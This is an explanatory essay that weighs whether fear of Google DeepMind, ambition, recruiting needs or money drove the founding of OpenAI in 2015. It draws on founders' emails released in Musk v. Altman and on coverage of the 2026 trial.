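# Did fear of Google DeepMind drive the founding of OpenAI in 2015?

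## How OpenAI was founded and what is disputed about it

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a small group of engineers and researchers announced it on 11 December 2015. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and to spread its benefits widely. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in January 2014, was already pursuing AGI. According to a popular account, the founders acted in a rush because they were alarmed by Google and DeepMind, and in doing so set off a race among AI developers. Until 2024 outsiders had to judge this account mostly from interviews and public remarks. Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI has since made much of the founders' private correspondence public.

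### The people and the 200 days

In 2015 Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a Californian firm that invests small sums in many start-ups in return for shares. Musk ran the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, did much of the early recruiting and is now OpenAI's president. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher, left Google to join and became chief scientist. DeepMind's central figure was Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, was its chief executive when it bought DeepMind.

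The founding of OpenAI began on 25 May 2015, when Altman wrote to Musk that someone other than Google should build AGI first, and ended with the announcement on 11 December. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, includes the plan Altman sent Musk on 24 June. Altman wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when that was unclear: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

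The plan for oversight changed twice before the launch. In October Altman proposed a safety board that would start with himself and Musk and hold a "second key" to any dangerous release, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). By 20 November he was proposing a nonprofit called YC AI, whose ordinary board of directors would hold that power, with Sutskever as the third member. Musk objected that this sounded like a YC subsidiary. On 8 December the founders incorporated a separate nonprofit, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs.

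| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman suggests an AI laboratory to Musk |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman sends a fuller plan and Musk agrees to it |
| 8 December 2015 | The founders incorporate OpenAI as a nonprofit |
| 11 December 2015 | The founders announce OpenAI |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves the board |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces a for-profit subsidiary |
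| February and August 2024 | Musk sues, first in a California state court and then in federal court |
| 27 April 2026 | The federal trial opens in Oakland, California |
| 18 May 2026 | The jury finds that Musk sued too late, and the judge accepts the verdict |

### Three claims that can fail separately

The popular account combines claims about motive, conduct and consequences. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

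The claim about motive, or the fear explanation, is that alarm about Google or DeepMind controlling AGI caused the founding of OpenAI. Worried emails are not enough to establish it, because people can worry about a rival and still act for other reasons. The explanation is true only if, without that worry, the founders would have started no laboratory, started one much later, or built something recognisably different.

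Ambition is one rival explanation. Altman and Musk may have wanted to build a historic technology themselves, in which case Google mattered mainly because it was ahead. Another explanation is recruitment. First-rate AI researchers were scarce, and a new laboratory had to give them a reason to turn down better-paid jobs. Opposition to Google supplied one. When Musk edited the announcement in December 2015, he told Altman that its "whole point" was "to attract top talent". Alarm expressed for that purpose may have been salesmanship, although the founders may also have believed it. A third explanation is money, including researchers' pay and shares, the donations the laboratory needed, and any gains the founders hoped for later. Altman's June plan promised researchers "significant financial upside", mainly through YC shares.

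All of these motives are compatible with fear, and the founders may not have shared a single motive. Musk could have been frightened, Altman ambitious, and the researchers attracted by the colleagues they would have. The fear explanation is therefore most doubtful as a claim about the founders as a group, and easier to test person by person.

The claim about conduct is that the founders rushed. Two hundred days from first email to launch is quick, but it was hasty only if they made decisions without information they could have obtained, when waiting would have done little harm. Signing up a colleague today because a competitor will make an offer tomorrow is quick without being hasty. But people who have months to spare and never ask an expert about the central choice are hasty, however slowly they act. The founders could have been careful or careless whether or not they were afraid.

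In a race, developers speed up or spend less on safety because they expect rivals to get there first. OpenAI could have started one whatever its founders felt in 2015. Their alarm could also have been sincere even if a race was already under way or would have come anyway for commercial reasons. The founders' emails are only indirect evidence of whether OpenAI started a race. Testing that requires evidence of what Google and other developers did afterwards, and an estimate of what they would have done had OpenAI never existed.

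### How the evidence became public

OpenAI published the first large batch of emails on its website in March 2024, shortly after Musk's first suit, and published more in December 2024. It chose both sets to answer Musk. Musk's lawyers made their own selection of emails for his court filings. In 2025 lawyers took depositions, which are sworn testimony given before a trial, and attached excerpts to their motions. Finally, during the trial in April and May 2026, the court released exhibits, which are numbered documents put in evidence. The Verge listed and summarized those from 29 and 30 April.

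Each selection left gaps. The *Email Archives* compilation jumps from 24 June to 20 November 2015, so it omits the October exchange about money and the safety board, which became Exhibit 7 at the trial. It also lacks Exhibit 12, a November exchange in which Musk criticised DeepMind by name. Some of the text it does include is redacted, including two passages by Musk in a February 2016 email about DeepMind's chances of success, and the name of a correspondent who warned him in January 2016 that giving AI away might be dangerous. The public version of the motion in which OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the main claims without a trial is also redacted.

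Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed many of these redactions in her ruling on that motion, dated 15 January 2026 and available on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She observed that many of the requests concerned information irrelevant to the motions before her, and said she would look again at anything the parties used at trial. This gives some reassurance that the redactions do not hide decisive evidence about 2015. The record has a larger gap because Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Google or DeepMind. It therefore includes many of the founders' messages about DeepMind but few that people at DeepMind wrote to each other. The emails also often refer to the founders' phone calls, but nobody kept transcripts of them.

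The Verge quoted a purpose clause from OpenAI's articles of incorporation about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The judge instead quoted one about funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". Her version is more authoritative, and the difference matters for assessing how prominent AGI was in the founding papers.

Testimony presents a different difficulty, because the witnesses were describing events about ten years old, after a bitter falling-out and with a great deal at stake. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk sought $150 billion in damages, to go to a charitable trust; other reports gave $134 billion. Musk also owned a competing AI developer. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI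 avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Several witnesses questioned Altman's honesty. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no decisive document after two weeks of testimony. The judge said the case depended on whom the jurors believed.

Musk and OpenAI agreed that the laboratory was built to counter Google, but their agreement is less reliable than usual because the story suited both of them. It helped Musk argue that he had given money for a public-spirited mission. It also helped OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that the later restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The judge's ruling, as reproduced by FindLaw, treats it as undisputed that the founders concluded "after months of discussion" that someone other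 than Google should develop AGI. But the phrase about Google comes from Altman's first email on the subject, which he sent before those months of discussion. In a footnote, the judge added that the parties might still disagree about the import or framing of such facts. Her summary is good evidence of what the founders wrote, but much weaker evidence of why they acted.

Documents from 2015 are free of hindsight, but people wrote them for a purpose. Altman was trying to win over Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI, and Brockman was trying to hire people. Private notes can be more revealing than letters. During the 2017 dispute over control of OpenAI, Brockman's personal files conflicted with the assurances he was giving Musk. For 2015, the most telling evidence is what people wrote when they weren't trying to persuade anyone, or what they made personal sacrifices to do.

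### The verdict and what it left undecided

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that these gifts had created a charitable trust, on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and that Altman and Brockman broke its terms by building a profit-making business. The jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, and took less than two hours to reject the case unanimously. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, as OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

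On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about whether Musk had sued in time. The law gave him a few years to sue from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong. He filed the federal suit in August 2024, and the cut-off dates for discovery on the three counts fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to Musk's own testimony that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017, and to the terms for the new for-profit company that Altman sent him in August 2018. Musk answered that OpenAI changed gradually and that he grasped the extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026), the jurors concluded that he had known enough to sue years earlier.

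So the verdict does not reveal the founders' motives in 2015. A ruling on the substance would not have revealed much either. The jurors would have had to decide whether Musk attached conditions to his gifts and whether OpenAI broke them, and he could have attached strict conditions whether he gave out of fear, ambition or both. The trial also did not test whether fear of AGI was reasonable. Gonzalez Rogers did not want a debate about the dangers of AI in her courtroom, and she barred the AI researcher Stuart Russell from using the word "extinction" before the jury.

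Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because when a claim expired is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report of 26 November that draws on Reuters, recalls the May defeat and mentions no ruling on appeal. It covers a separate suit, which a Texas jury will hear in March 2027, in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market.

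The original case is also still open in the trial court, because the May trial covered only three of Musk's many claims. On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator for his antitrust claims and everything else without a final judgment, as MLex reported in *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's counterclaims include allegations about the founding. In August Musk responded to 127 of its allegations and denied, among other things, that he was "incensed" when he left the board in 2018, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). More documents from 2015 may come out unless the two sides settle.

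## The case that fear of Google drove the founding

Musk is the main advocate of the fear explanation, but reporters have often adopted it too. Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, for instance, says that Musk and Altman started OpenAI in large part to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis. A reader commenting on the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives* argued that OpenAI would not have launched without Musk's support, and that Musk gave it because he was afraid of Page being in charge of a successful AGI project.

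The first half of that argument is fairly well supported. On 21 November 2015, Sutskever assumed in a text message to Brockman that Musk would be "bankrolling it". The next day, Musk offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide of a promised $1 billion. The second half depends on what Musk believed at the time. Even if both halves are true, they mainly explain how OpenAI got its money. Altman, who proposed the laboratory, and the researchers who joined it may have had other reasons.

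### Musk, Hassabis and Page

Musk was worrying about AI well before Altman wrote to him. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk traces the worry to 2012, when Hassabis visited SpaceX. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if a catastrophe struck Earth, and Hassabis suggested that AI could be such a catastrophe. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind, partly to monitor it. When he heard that Google meant to buy the company, he tried to raise money for a competing offer and told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. If Isaacson is right, Musk acted on his distrust of Google more than a year before anyone proposed OpenAI. But much of the story rests on Musk's recollections, which he gave after falling out with Page.

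Page and Musk had been close friends. In a 2023 television interview, quoted by the commenter on the email compilation, Musk recalled staying at Page's house and talking about AI safety late into the night. He came to think that Page wasn't taking it seriously enough and wanted to create a digital superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. At some point Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quoted Musk as saying on his first day of testimony, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Musk described OpenAI as intended to be a counterweight to Google.

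The physicist Max Tegmark also witnessed the insult. He heard Musk and Page argue at a party and described the exchange in his book *Life 3.0* in 2017, years before the lawsuit. Accounts differ on when the quarrel happened. Roytburg reported that Musk's concerns crystallised at a meeting with Page in 2015. Isaacson put the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while a 2023 New York Times article by Cade Metz and colleagues put it at his birthday party in July 2015. If July 2015 is right, Page called Musk a specieist more than a month after Altman had suggested a laboratory. The insult could then have made Musk more willing to fund OpenAI, but it could not have been the source of the idea.

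Musk's sworn account of how his friendship with Page ended also fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI began with an insult. In a deposition on 26 September 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he said that Page stopped being friends with him because OpenAI recruited Sutskever. Page, his fellow Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis had all tried hard to keep Sutskever, who committed to OpenAI only on 11 December 2015. So Musk and Page were apparently still friends throughout the founding. Musk could have feared a friend's plans and financed a competitor. But the later break may also have led him to remember the quarrel as more decisive than it was.

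Musk also had reasons to tell the story this way. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he presented himself as a guardian of AI safety, while OpenAI answered that he had been content with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it. He did not invent the story for the trial, since he told it on television the year before he first sued, but by then he was already setting up xAI, a competitor to OpenAI.

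Musk's funding decisions are better evidence than what he said in court. In January 2015, four months before Altman's email, he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of AI and other technologies, for research on making AI safe. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), which also predates the lawsuits, reports the gift. By the end of the year he had promised far more to a laboratory that would try to build the technology he feared. A general fear of AI doesn't explain that change, because he could have kept funding safety research. A fear that Google would build AGI first and keep it would explain the change, but so would a wish to build AGI himself, so the gift alone cannot settle the question.

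### Altman's email of 25 May 2015

Altman's first email to Musk about a laboratory is only a few sentences long. It contains an argument in four steps:

1. Humanity will almost certainly develop AI, whatever anyone does to stop it.
2. If so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.
3. YC might therefore start a "Manhattan Project for AI".
4. Many of the top 50 or so researchers would join, if a nonprofit held the technology for the world and the staff could earn what people earn at a successful start-up.

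Altman wrote that he had been thinking a lot about whether AI could be stopped, but he gave Musk only his conclusion that it couldn't. That was a reasonable opinion in 2015, when several large companies were already competing for AI researchers. But it is a weaker reason to build AI than it seems, because a technology that nobody can stop may still arrive ten years earlier or later, and people could use those ten years to work on safety or pass laws. Altman concluded that they should build it without considering whether anyone could slow it down.

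He also supported regulation, but as an addition to the laboratory rather than an alternative to it. The email ends with a promise to support regulation aggressively, and by June he was planning a public letter calling for constraints on AI. But on 24 June he told Musk that they should get the laboratory going before releasing the letter, partly because he thought more people would then support the letter.

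The step about Google rests on three assumptions. The first is that Google would otherwise develop AGI first. This was plausible, and people outside OpenAI shared the view. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed in his 2025 deposition that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015, PC Gamer reported. The second assumption is that the first developer of AGI would have a lasting say over how people used it. Altman did not defend this, and it is far from obvious, since competitors usually catch up with a new technology within a few years. The third is that another developer would do better than Google. This worry about Google is central to the fear explanation, but Altman gave no reason for it and did not mention DeepMind, Hassabis or Page. Perhaps he thought Musk needed no convincing, though Musk's lawyers and others have accused him of echoing Musk's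 fears to win Musk over.

Altman gave part of the missing reason a month later, in his June plan. He wrote that the laboratory should use AGI for "individual empowerment", which he called the "distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Brockman explained the thinking in March 2016, in draft answers for a Wired fact-checker. He wrote that if many agents had roughly equal capabilities, they could keep any single bad actor in check, but added that he would not claim to have all the answers. On this view, Google was dangerous only because it might have AGI to itself, and any other company in its position would have been dangerous too. Yet Altman's plan left the difficult decisions to five people, so control of OpenAI would also have been rather concentrated.

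The first two steps do not lead specifically to YC, since a university, a government or an international body would also have been someone other than Google. Altman put this part as a question ("Any thoughts on whether it would be good"), which suggests that he had not settled it. He drew a comparison with the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its founders began it largely because they feared that Germany would have one first, so anyone who accepts the comparison has already accepted that there is a contest and that losing it would be a disaster. Altman also assumed that a new competitor would not make Google move faster.

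The email is therefore strong evidence that competition with Google was part of the idea from the start, but weak evidence of how frightened Altman was. He gave concern about Google as his reason for wanting a laboratory before he had discussed its structure, staff or budget with Musk. But he wrote calmly, and he was writing to a potential backer. Musk's reply to this first proposal two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation", was strikingly mild for a man whose fear of Google supposedly created OpenAI, though he may have said more by phone.

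### "Freemind" and the question about Hassabis

By November Musk was much more forthcoming. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises an exchange in which Musk told Altman about a "great call" with Brockman and proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind". He liked the name because it suggested digital intelligence that would be freely available to everyone, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the one ring gives its maker power over the other rings. Musk probably wrote to Altman on 22 November, since Brockman thanked Musk for a call that day.

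In the same exchange, he called AI potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat" and wrote that "action should follow belief". He offered to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla and to admit publicly that he was closely involved, which he expected to shock many people.

This is the best evidence from the founding itself that fear of Google drove it. Musk did not need to persuade Altman, who had brought him the idea six months earlier. He was also making a costly commitment, and he named DeepMind as the example to avoid. He objected to one organisation having power over everyone and proposed making the technology widely available to prevent that.

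Musk's emails over the next two days make the name "Freemind" look less like a declaration against DeepMind. The emails appear in *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes court documents. On 23 November Brockman sent Musk his and Altman's three favorite names: Axon, AI Summer and Difference Engine. Musk replied that he was going back and forth on "Freemind" and also liked "Freeman", after the scientist hero of the video game *Half-Life*, because it sounded to him like "maximum freedom of action for humanity". This time he did not mention DeepMind. Early the next morning he said he would support Brockman's new suggestion, "Cogito", which is Latin for "I think". By 3 December he was proposing "Open AI Institute".

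The contrast with DeepMind in the name "Freemind" was Musk's own. Altman answered Musk's suggestion with offers of a building and legal help and with other names. None of the names that he and Brockman proposed referred to a rival. An axon is a nerve fibre, and the Difference Engine was Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century calculating machine. Digital Today's *OpenAI nearly named Freemind*, which relays a report by Business Insider, treats the exchange as evidence that Musk and Altman shared plans for an organisation to respond to DeepMind, but the name is not enough to show that.

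*Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, Digitpatrox's repost of an article from The Verge, describes Brockman's testimony in May 2026. Brockman said that Musk talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and that Musk was "very consistent and fixated" on the subject. He also described a dinner about AI with Musk and Altman, where the first thing he remembered Musk asking was, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

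Brockman was a defendant, and portraying Musk as fixated helped a defence that cast him as hungry for control. Still, Musk's question is specific and fits what he wrote privately in 2016. But the article doesn't date the dinner, and "early years" could mean any time from 2015 to 2018. If the dinner took place before December 2015, Musk was already suspicious of Hassabis personally when he agreed to found OpenAI, though unsure enough to ask the others at the table for their opinion.

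### Four different fears

PC Gamer's writer wondered whether the founders distrusted Hassabis or simply did not want Google to control AGI. Both fears were involved, but the founders also worried about AI itself, whoever built it, and Musk worried about Page's attitude to human survival. The table separates the fears people expressed during the founding from those they expressed afterwards.

| Fear | Who expressed it in 2015 | Who expressed it later |
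|---|---|---|
| AI itself could be catastrophic | Musk and Altman | Musk, repeatedly |
| One company or person could control AGI | Altman, Musk and, more mildly, Brockman | All four founders |
| Page did not care enough about human survival | Musk, if Tegmark heard the quarrel that year | Musk, in interviews and testimony |
| Hassabis was personally dangerous | Possibly Musk, at the undated dinner | Musk from 2016, Brockman and Sutskever in 2017 |

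Each of these fears would have justified a different response. Someone afraid of AI itself should support safety research, regulation or delay, and has little reason to start another laboratory. Musk seems to have felt this tension. According to Field, when he asked Nvidia's chief executive for a supercomputer for OpenAI in April 2016, he hoped the founders were not "paving the road to hell with good intentions". Yet outsiders noticed the fear of AI itself first. Three days after the launch, Clancy and Lashinsky (2015) introduced OpenAI in the Fortune newsletter *Data Sheet* by asking whether readers were frightened of intelligent machines dominating humankind. They described its founders as wanting to tip the scales in favour of humans.

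The founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that intended to spread its technology widely. This design makes most sense as a response to the fear that one company or person would control AGI. Someone afraid of Page could have been satisfied with any developer whose owner cared about people, including a secretive company owned by Musk, and someone afraid of Hassabis could have hoped for a change of leadership at DeepMind. Musk's 8 December draft of the announcement warned against power that was "overly concentrated", and Altman's version objected to AI being "concentrated in the hands of the few". Musk told Altman that the draft was meant to attract researchers, but the private "Freemind" email contains the same idea.

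In the 2015 emails collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, nobody mentions Page or Hassabis by name. The founders wrote about Google or DeepMind, usually about their budgets or their attempts to keep staff. Musk helped to plan OpenAI in these emails, but they contain no reference to the insult he later presented as the reason for founding it. The founders may have been franker on the phone.

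The difference between fearing Hassabis and fearing concentrated power became important inside OpenAI in September 2017, when Musk wanted initial control of a proposed for-profit company. Brockman and Sutskever told him that they shared his concern about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator. Their agreement about Hassabis may have been partly tactical, since it helped them argue against Musk. Their objection to giving anyone sole control was firmer, since they risked losing their largest donor over it.

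### What the founders wrote after the launch

Much of the most quoted language dates from after the founding, but writers often date it earlier. For example, Brockman and Sutskever wrote the "dictatorship" phrase in the September 2017 email, when they were describing Musk's concern back to him. By then the two laboratories had been competing for almost two years. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* attributes the phrase to Musk and presents it alongside an email he wrote in 2016.

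The first email about DeepMind after the launch was the January 2016 warning about giving AI away, and it was friendly. The version in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies the sender as Hassabis. He wished Musk's family a happy new year, congratulated him on landing a rocket and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as AGI came closer, and Musk answered "Yup". Neither questioned Hassabis's motives in this exchange, though Musk had an obvious opportunity to.

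Seven weeks later Musk's tone was very different. On 19 February he told Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that DeepMind's chance of creating AGI would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so the figure may have been deliberately high. When Brockman asked on 22 February how much to offer new researchers, Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news.

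Musk was probably sincere about this, since he was writing privately to a colleague who already worked for him and was agreeing to spend more money. But any of several events since the founding could have turned a worry into extreme stress. On 27 January DeepMind had announced that AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional player at the board game Go on equal terms, which fits Musk's remark that DeepMind was "obviously making major progress". DeepMind had also fought to keep the researchers OpenAI wanted, and Musk had lost Page's friendship over Sutskever.

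The phrase "one mind to rule the world" in Musk's February email closely resembles the ring he had written about in November, so it is fair to conclude that he already objected to DeepMind's supposed ambitions during the founding. But the February email is more intense, and it would be wrong to infer that he was already in the state of mind he described there.

In another email from 2016, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that a dinner with Hassabis had been "extremely alarming". He compared DeepMind to a team in American football's Super Bowl and OpenAI to one in the Puppy Bowl, a television programme in which puppies play with toys. The article that Digitpatrox reposted places the dinner before OpenAI's founding, which would make it important evidence of motive. But the article gives no date for the dinner and only a year for the email.

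The date of Musk's dinner with Hassabis is unknown, so the email is not safe evidence of why Musk founded OpenAI. Musk was comparing DeepMind with OpenAI, which already existed, and demanded that OpenAI "step up our game dramatically". He seems more likely to have been reacting to a recent dinner than to one before the launch, although he may have been recalling an older conversation to make a point. The article also quotes inexactly, changing the "safety problem" in Hassabis's January warning to the "AI problem". The full exhibit might settle the date if Musk mentioned when or where he and Hassabis had met.

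Musk gave his plainest explanation of the founding on 27 April 2016, in a comment prepared for the journalist Maureen Dowd. He wrote that AI was a double-edged sword and that the wise course was to be cautious and make sure that no one company or person controlled it, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." He wrote this four months after the launch and long before his lawsuit, but it was meant for publication. He didn't name Google or anyone who worked there. Privately, he was preoccupied that year with catching up. By December he was telling associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the nonprofit structure might have been a mistake because it had reduced OpenAI's sense of urgency.

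Musk's later emails make it less likely that his alarm in 2015 was only a slogan for recruiting researchers, because he would then have had little reason to keep returning to it in private for years. The emails cannot show how much of that alarm existed before OpenAI and DeepMind became rivals.

### The founders one by one

The fear explanation is well supported for Musk. He had paid for safety research before Altman wrote to him, and he objected to DeepMind's approach in a private email during the founding. That objection helps explain how much money and time he promised. If he hadn't worried about who would control AGI, he might well have kept giving to groups like the Future of Life Institute. The evidence is strongest for his fear that one company would control AGI. It is weaker for Page's insult as the decisive cause, because the date is uncertain and their friendship survived it, and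 weaker still for a fear of Hassabis personally before 2016.

Altman raised Google before Musk did, at least in writing, and he voiced concern about AI in the hands of a few from May to December. But almost all the evidence of his fear comes from emails to Musk and drafts for the public, which were meant to persuade. When he did write urgently about DeepMind, on the morning of the launch, he was worried that it would outbid OpenAI for staff, which does not show that he thought it was a danger to the world.

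Brockman's emails from the founding show little alarm. On 22 November he told Musk that he hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely". He wanted people to talk about humanity winning rather than any particular company, which is a mild version of the concern about concentrated power. He also had a practical reason, since he thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. At the trial he described the fixation on Hassabis as Musk's and did not say he shared it.

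Sutskever worked at Google, so he had the closest view of it. According to Musk, Sutskever changed his mind several times about leaving, which would be odd if he thought Google was about to endanger humanity. His warning about an AGI dictatorship came almost two years later. When Musk wrote in February 2016 about the odds of DeepMind succeeding, Sutskever replied that nobody could build AGI yet because the field still lacked key ideas.

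## The case that ambition drove the founding

Musk and Altman have each accused the other of wanting OpenAI for himself. Musk says Altman hoped to lead the building of AGI and exploited Musk's fears to get Musk's money and name. OpenAI's lawyers say Musk wanted control, left when he couldn't have it, and sued because he resented the others' success. One of the lawyers, William Savitt, said his clients "had the nerve to go on and succeed without him" (Fortune, 2026).

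Both accusations could be true, but they weaken the fear explanation only if Altman or Musk would have backed a lab like OpenAI even if he had thought Google was harmless.

### Did Altman tell Musk what he wanted to hear?

Musk alleged in his federal complaint of August 2024 that Altman and Brockman "intentionally courted and deceived" him by preying on his concern about AI's dangers, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Accuses Sam Altman of Mishandling OpenAI in New Suit* (2024). Altman allegedly presented OpenAI to him as a "meaningful counterweight" to DeepMind and assured him that a nonprofit would stay neutral and put safety first. Musk's lawyers called this "the hook for Altman's long con", National Review reported.

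Altman conned Musk only if he disbelieved what he said or already planned to abandon it. Fortune (2024) predicted that Musk would struggle to prove such a plan without clear evidence, and the founders' published emails from 2015 contain no sign of one. A milder accusation is that Altman shaped his message to suit Musk, whether or not he believed it.

On 25 February 2015, three months before he first emailed Musk to propose a laboratory, Altman published a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In part 2, on 2 March, he argued that governments should regulate it. He thought regulation would ideally slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys, because a great deal would depend on the first superhuman system.

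These posts make it unlikely that Altman invented his alarm for the pitch in May. But Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat" in October 2014, so Altman could have been echoing him. The second post also shows how easily fear can justify ambition, because anyone who thinks the first developer of AI will matter enormously, and that he is one of the good guys, has a reason to build it himself.

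The journalist Karen Hao (2025) opens her critical history *Empire of AI* with a private dinner held at Altman's invitation in the summer of 2015. According to a review at Prometheus Root, she depicts Altman as someone who "mirrors back what his audience wants to hear". In an interview with Big Think, Hao said that Altman and Musk "already had an egotistical motive" when they founded OpenAI. But the interviewer summarised her view as a mixture of concern for civilisation and a desire to beat competitors, so she doesn't seem to think ambition rules out fear.

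The emails from 2015 only partly fit the claim that Altman was mirroring Musk. Altman wrote about spreading AI widely for "individual empowerment" in June, five months before Musk proposed the name "Freemind", so Altman expressed the idea first in the written record. But the two may well have talked between Altman's first email and his June plan, and Altman could have picked up the idea from Musk then.

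A clearer example comes from 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether to set up a for-profit company. On 20 September Altman wrote to Musk, who had just told the others to leave or continue as a nonprofit, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 6 November he spoke privately with Brockman and Sutskever, who wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Brockman's notes, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Altman told them that if they weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, they should "figure out the b-corp".

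Altman told each audience something it would welcome. He may not have been deceiving anyone, since he could have liked the nonprofit and still cared more about keeping his colleagues. According to the same notes, he said he was much more interested in the two of them being motivated. But people who compared what he had told them understandably came away distrustful.

In February 2023, Altman was still appealing to the fear he shared with Musk. In an exchange Heath published in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, Altman called Musk his hero and pleaded with him to stop attacking OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI had made sure neither Google nor anyone else was on course for sole control of AGI, "which i believe we both think is critical". He may have been sincere, but he also knew this argument would appeal to Musk.

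Even if Musk's accusation is entirely correct, fear still played a part in the founding, because Altman could exploit Musk's fear only if Musk had it. Ambition would then explain why Altman proposed the laboratory, but fear would still explain why Musk paid for it.

### Altman's place in the plans of 2015

Altman gave himself a seat on every governing body he proposed that year, from the group of five in June to the three-member board in November. The close ties to YC that Musk objected to in November would also have strengthened Altman's position.

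But Altman gave way, and OpenAI became independent of YC. He also didn't plan to run it day to day. In June he expected to find someone else to lead the team, and he thought that person probably shouldn't sit on the governing board. He kept his job at YC until 2019, while Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI full time. It seems more likely that he wanted to start something important and have a say in it than that he was determined to lead the building of AGI himself. He may have become more ambitious as OpenAI's prospects improved. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that by 2017 both he and Musk wanted to be chief executive.

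### The negotiation over control in 2017

In the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. They then had to decide how much of OpenAI each of them deserved, which they had not had to do in 2015 because a nonprofit has no shareholders.

In August they discussed an equal split among the four of them. Brockman testified that Musk rejected it and said he could start another AI company tomorrow, adding, "One tweet is all it takes", according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. They also had a heated meeting that month at a mansion Musk had bought near San Francisco. Musk had given Brockman and Sutskever new Teslas beforehand, and Brockman recalled thinking that Musk was about to hit him, according to WIRED's *'I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me'*. By then Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, was withholding Musk's usual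 quarterly donation of $5 million, and later in August Musk told him to continue.

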